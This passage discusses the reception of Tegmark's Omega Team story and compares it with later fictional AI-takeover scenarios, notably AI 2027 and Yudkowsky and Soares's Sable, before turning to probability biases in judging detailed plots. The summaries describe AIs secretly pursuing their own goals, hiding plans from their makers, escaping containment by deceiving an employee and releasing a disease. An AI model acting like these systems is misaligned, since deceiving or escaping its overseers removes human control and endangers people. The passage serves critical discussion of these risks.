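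**Narrow or general.** Prometheus begins as a specialist in programming AI and learns other skills over the weekend. Thompson comments that GPT-4 was already general. Real systems could write essays and pass school exams years before they could do much AI research, the opposite order from Prometheus. That makes the Omegas' secret harder to imagine today, because a team that builds a general system first will usually want to sell it, and its customers then learn roughly what it can do.

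Neither GPT-7 nor Gemini 5 had appeared by October 2026, when OpenAI had reached GPT-6 and Google Gemini 4.

### Classes, study guides and a podcast

In 2024, students at Washington State University Vancouver read the story and answered three questions: what was missing from the scenario, what went wrong, and how people could avoid the bad outcomes and get the good ones. The second question implies that something went wrong, although Tegmark ends the story with the Omegas successful and much of the world better off.

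In *Complacency of the Omega Team*, one student wrote that the team "just went with the flow" and had no long-term plan, clear leader or concern for ethics. This is only partly right, because a chief executive picks the team, the Omegas prepare the film company's website and press releases before the launch, and Prometheus draws up a growth plan in its first week. But the student noticed a real gap, since Tegmark never says what the Omegas want to do with the world once they control it.

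The same student argued that the Omegas came to depend on Prometheus so much that it controlled them. In the story they seem to follow its advice on politics and business every time, and they would find it hard to judge a plan made by something far more intelligent than they are. They do restrict it, by keeping it away from computer games and robot factories, but only to prevent its escape. The student proposed ethics committees, which would slow the work down but give other people a say.

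In *Reading response*, another student was more concerned about secrecy. If one AI is going to run the world, the student wrote, "you would think the public would be involved". The student would have seen the story as "just a tale" ten years earlier but, because of what AI could do in 2024, now found it "a little scary".

SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's book has an essay question on whether the Omegas handle their power responsibly and whether someone should restrain Prometheus. In his review of the book, John Wyatt calls the opening "a fictional and highly positive scenario", whereas the students saw a dystopia or at least a warning. Wyatt also says that the team launches its software onto the internet, although this is what the Omegas take most care to avoid.

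On 22 December 2017, the podcast Data Skeptic (2017) replaced its regular programme with Rob Shapiro's reading of the story from the audiobook.

### Later stories of AI takeover

In the prelude, people make the decisions behind the takeover, but readers often remember the machine as the one that takes over. In Impett's summary, Prometheus itself manipulates elections and engineers the world state, and Nautilus printed the story under the line "How AI might take over the world". Two widely read scenarios from 2025 give the machine a much larger part than Tegmark does.

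*AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. Everyone knows that OpenBrain leads the field and is racing with China, but it keeps its best models to itself for months, and China steals one of them. A later model, Agent-4, speeds up research about fiftyfold and secretly works towards its own goals. After a whistleblower leaks a memo about it to the press, the story splits into two endings, depending on whether the people in charge slow down.

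In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI named Sable. Its makers set it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, and it uses the time to plan its escape. Once free, it gains money and human helpers, then releases a disease that makes people depend on AI for treatment.

| Scenario | Who acts | How secret | How fast | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
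| "The Tale of the Omega Team" | A team of people, advised by their AI | Nobody outside the team ever learns of Prometheus | AI overtakes its makers in a day, but the takeover needs years | The Omegas |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A company, its government and increasingly its AI | The company is famous, its best models are private | From superhuman programmer to superintelligence in about a year | AI, which kills almost everyone in 2030 |
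| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same company and government, with safer AI | A leak brings the danger into the open | Somewhat slower | A small committee of officials and company leaders |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The AI | Sable hides its plan from its makers | It forms the plan in one night and takes much longer to carry it out | AI, and humanity dies out |

Kokotajlo and his colleagues include most of what Tegmark leaves out: a close rival, spies, a worried government and an employee who leaks information. That leak is the kind of exposure Mathias Sundin expected to stop the Omegas. Even so, their slowdown ending is the closest of the three to Tegmark's, because a few people hold power over an AI that nobody else can match. The research on AI-enabled coups deals with the same danger.

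The two plots differ greatly in speed. A fiftyfold acceleration gives about a year of progress every week. Prometheus may make almost seven years of progress on its first day, which would be about 50 times faster than that.

These similarities don't show that the later writers borrowed from Tegmark. Yudkowsky was arguing about self-improving AI nearly a decade before *Life 3.0*, and all three plots start from Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Teachers now have other stories to choose from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives two scenarios in an appendix. One is *AI 2027*. In the other, Andrew Critch's "The Production Web", there are no conspirators. Many companies hand over more and more decisions to AI, until people can no longer stop the resulting economy.

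Tom Johnson, a technical writer in Seattle, read *Life 3.0* with a book club and compared Tegmark's story with Yudkowsky and Soares's. In *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, Johnson (2026) sees AI gaining power in both stories by a subtle, economic route that nobody would expect. He likens this to move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked odd to experts but proved brilliant. He also recalls the version in chapter 4 of Tegmark's book where Prometheus escapes by imitating an employee's dead wife.

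Johnson's comparison fits the escaped Prometheus better than the one in the prelude, where the Omegas choose the businesses. He thought Tegmark would write with more urgency today and spend less time on rearranging atoms. He also found the principles for safe AI that Tegmark helped draw up in 2017 "somewhat naive and unrealistic", given the competition between companies and between the United States and China. The Omegas face no such competition, which may be the most dated part of the story.

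### What Tegmark has said since

Tegmark returned to the story's main themes in an interview recorded in May 2022 and published as *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He asked listeners to imagine their least favourite political leader in charge of the company with the best AI, and then gradually in charge of the planet. He stressed that he was not talking about the machine taking over. The Omegas follow the same plan in the story, but under a more appealing chief executive.

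Tegmark also described a simpler route to power than the Omegas'. A company that built general AI and found the law in its way could use its wealth to win over its regulators, as the tobacco and oil industries had done. He thought that technology companies had already started to do this. Such a company would only have to become richer and better informed than its regulators, without hiding its AI or replacing the state's services.

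Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, had read Goodreads reviews of the book and said its imagined futures seemed to divide readers most. Some loved them, and others dismissed them as "idle and unhelpful speculation". Tegmark explained that he wanted people to discuss the future they would like. When students ask him for career advice, he doesn't let them only list what could go wrong, and he thought society was making that mistake with its many dystopian films.

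Tegmark still held that in an intelligence explosion, the time needed to build the next generation of AI could shrink from two years to two weeks or even two minutes. When Wiblin objected that improvements might get harder to find, Tegmark accepted the point and said he would not bet 100% on superintelligence.

Tegmark was unhappy with how AI had developed since he wrote the story. He had hoped that general AI would be harder to build and easier to understand. Instead, developers had made "gigantic black boxes" by adding data and computing power, a method simple enough for every company to try. He therefore no longer expected one brilliant team to work without competitors, and he found it hard to imagine humanity agreeing to stop for a while. Ten months later, his institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but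 the laboratories did not do so.

### Whether a detailed plot seems too likely

Brian Keating, who reviewed the book for Physics Today, noticed that Tegmark likes to open with a vivid, screenplay-like scene. Vivid details make a story more enjoyable, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Suppose a plan has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan then has a 0.8^8, or about 17%, chance of working. Many readers would guess higher because each step looks likely on its own.

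A related mistake is to judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper they described an experiment with 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the typical estimate was 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second.

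Critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that some of these results come from confusing questions. People make the mistake much less often when asked how many out of a hundred cases fit each description. Some people also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when it appears beside "feminist bank teller". That reading cannot explain the forecasters' answers, because each of them saw only one version. The invasion of Poland gave them a reason for the break that they might not have thought of themselves. Tegmark's plot repeatedly supplies such reasons, with the film money explaining the news channels and the news channels explaining the elections.

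Just imagining an event may make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then tended to think that the candidate they had imagined would win. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the Omega story has this effect, and readers' comments are mixed. A student found it a little scary, while Rose thought that Tegmark's many scenarios made the subject seem less real.

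A single plot can also lead people to underestimate a danger. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to judge the likelihood of various reasons why a car might not start, on a list ending with "all other problems". When the researchers removed about half of the named causes, the probability people gave to the last category should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. A reader who sees one route to world power may likewise overlook the routes that Tegmark did not describe.

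So a takeover could be likely even if the exact plot is not. If the Omegas had three independent ways to pay for their first film, including Mechanical Turk, and each had a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 87.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly when they compare humanity to someone playing a strong chess program, who can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. But the comparison assumes that the opponent is that much stronger and that a failed attempt would not expose it, whereas each way the Omegas tried to raise money would add a chance of getting caught.
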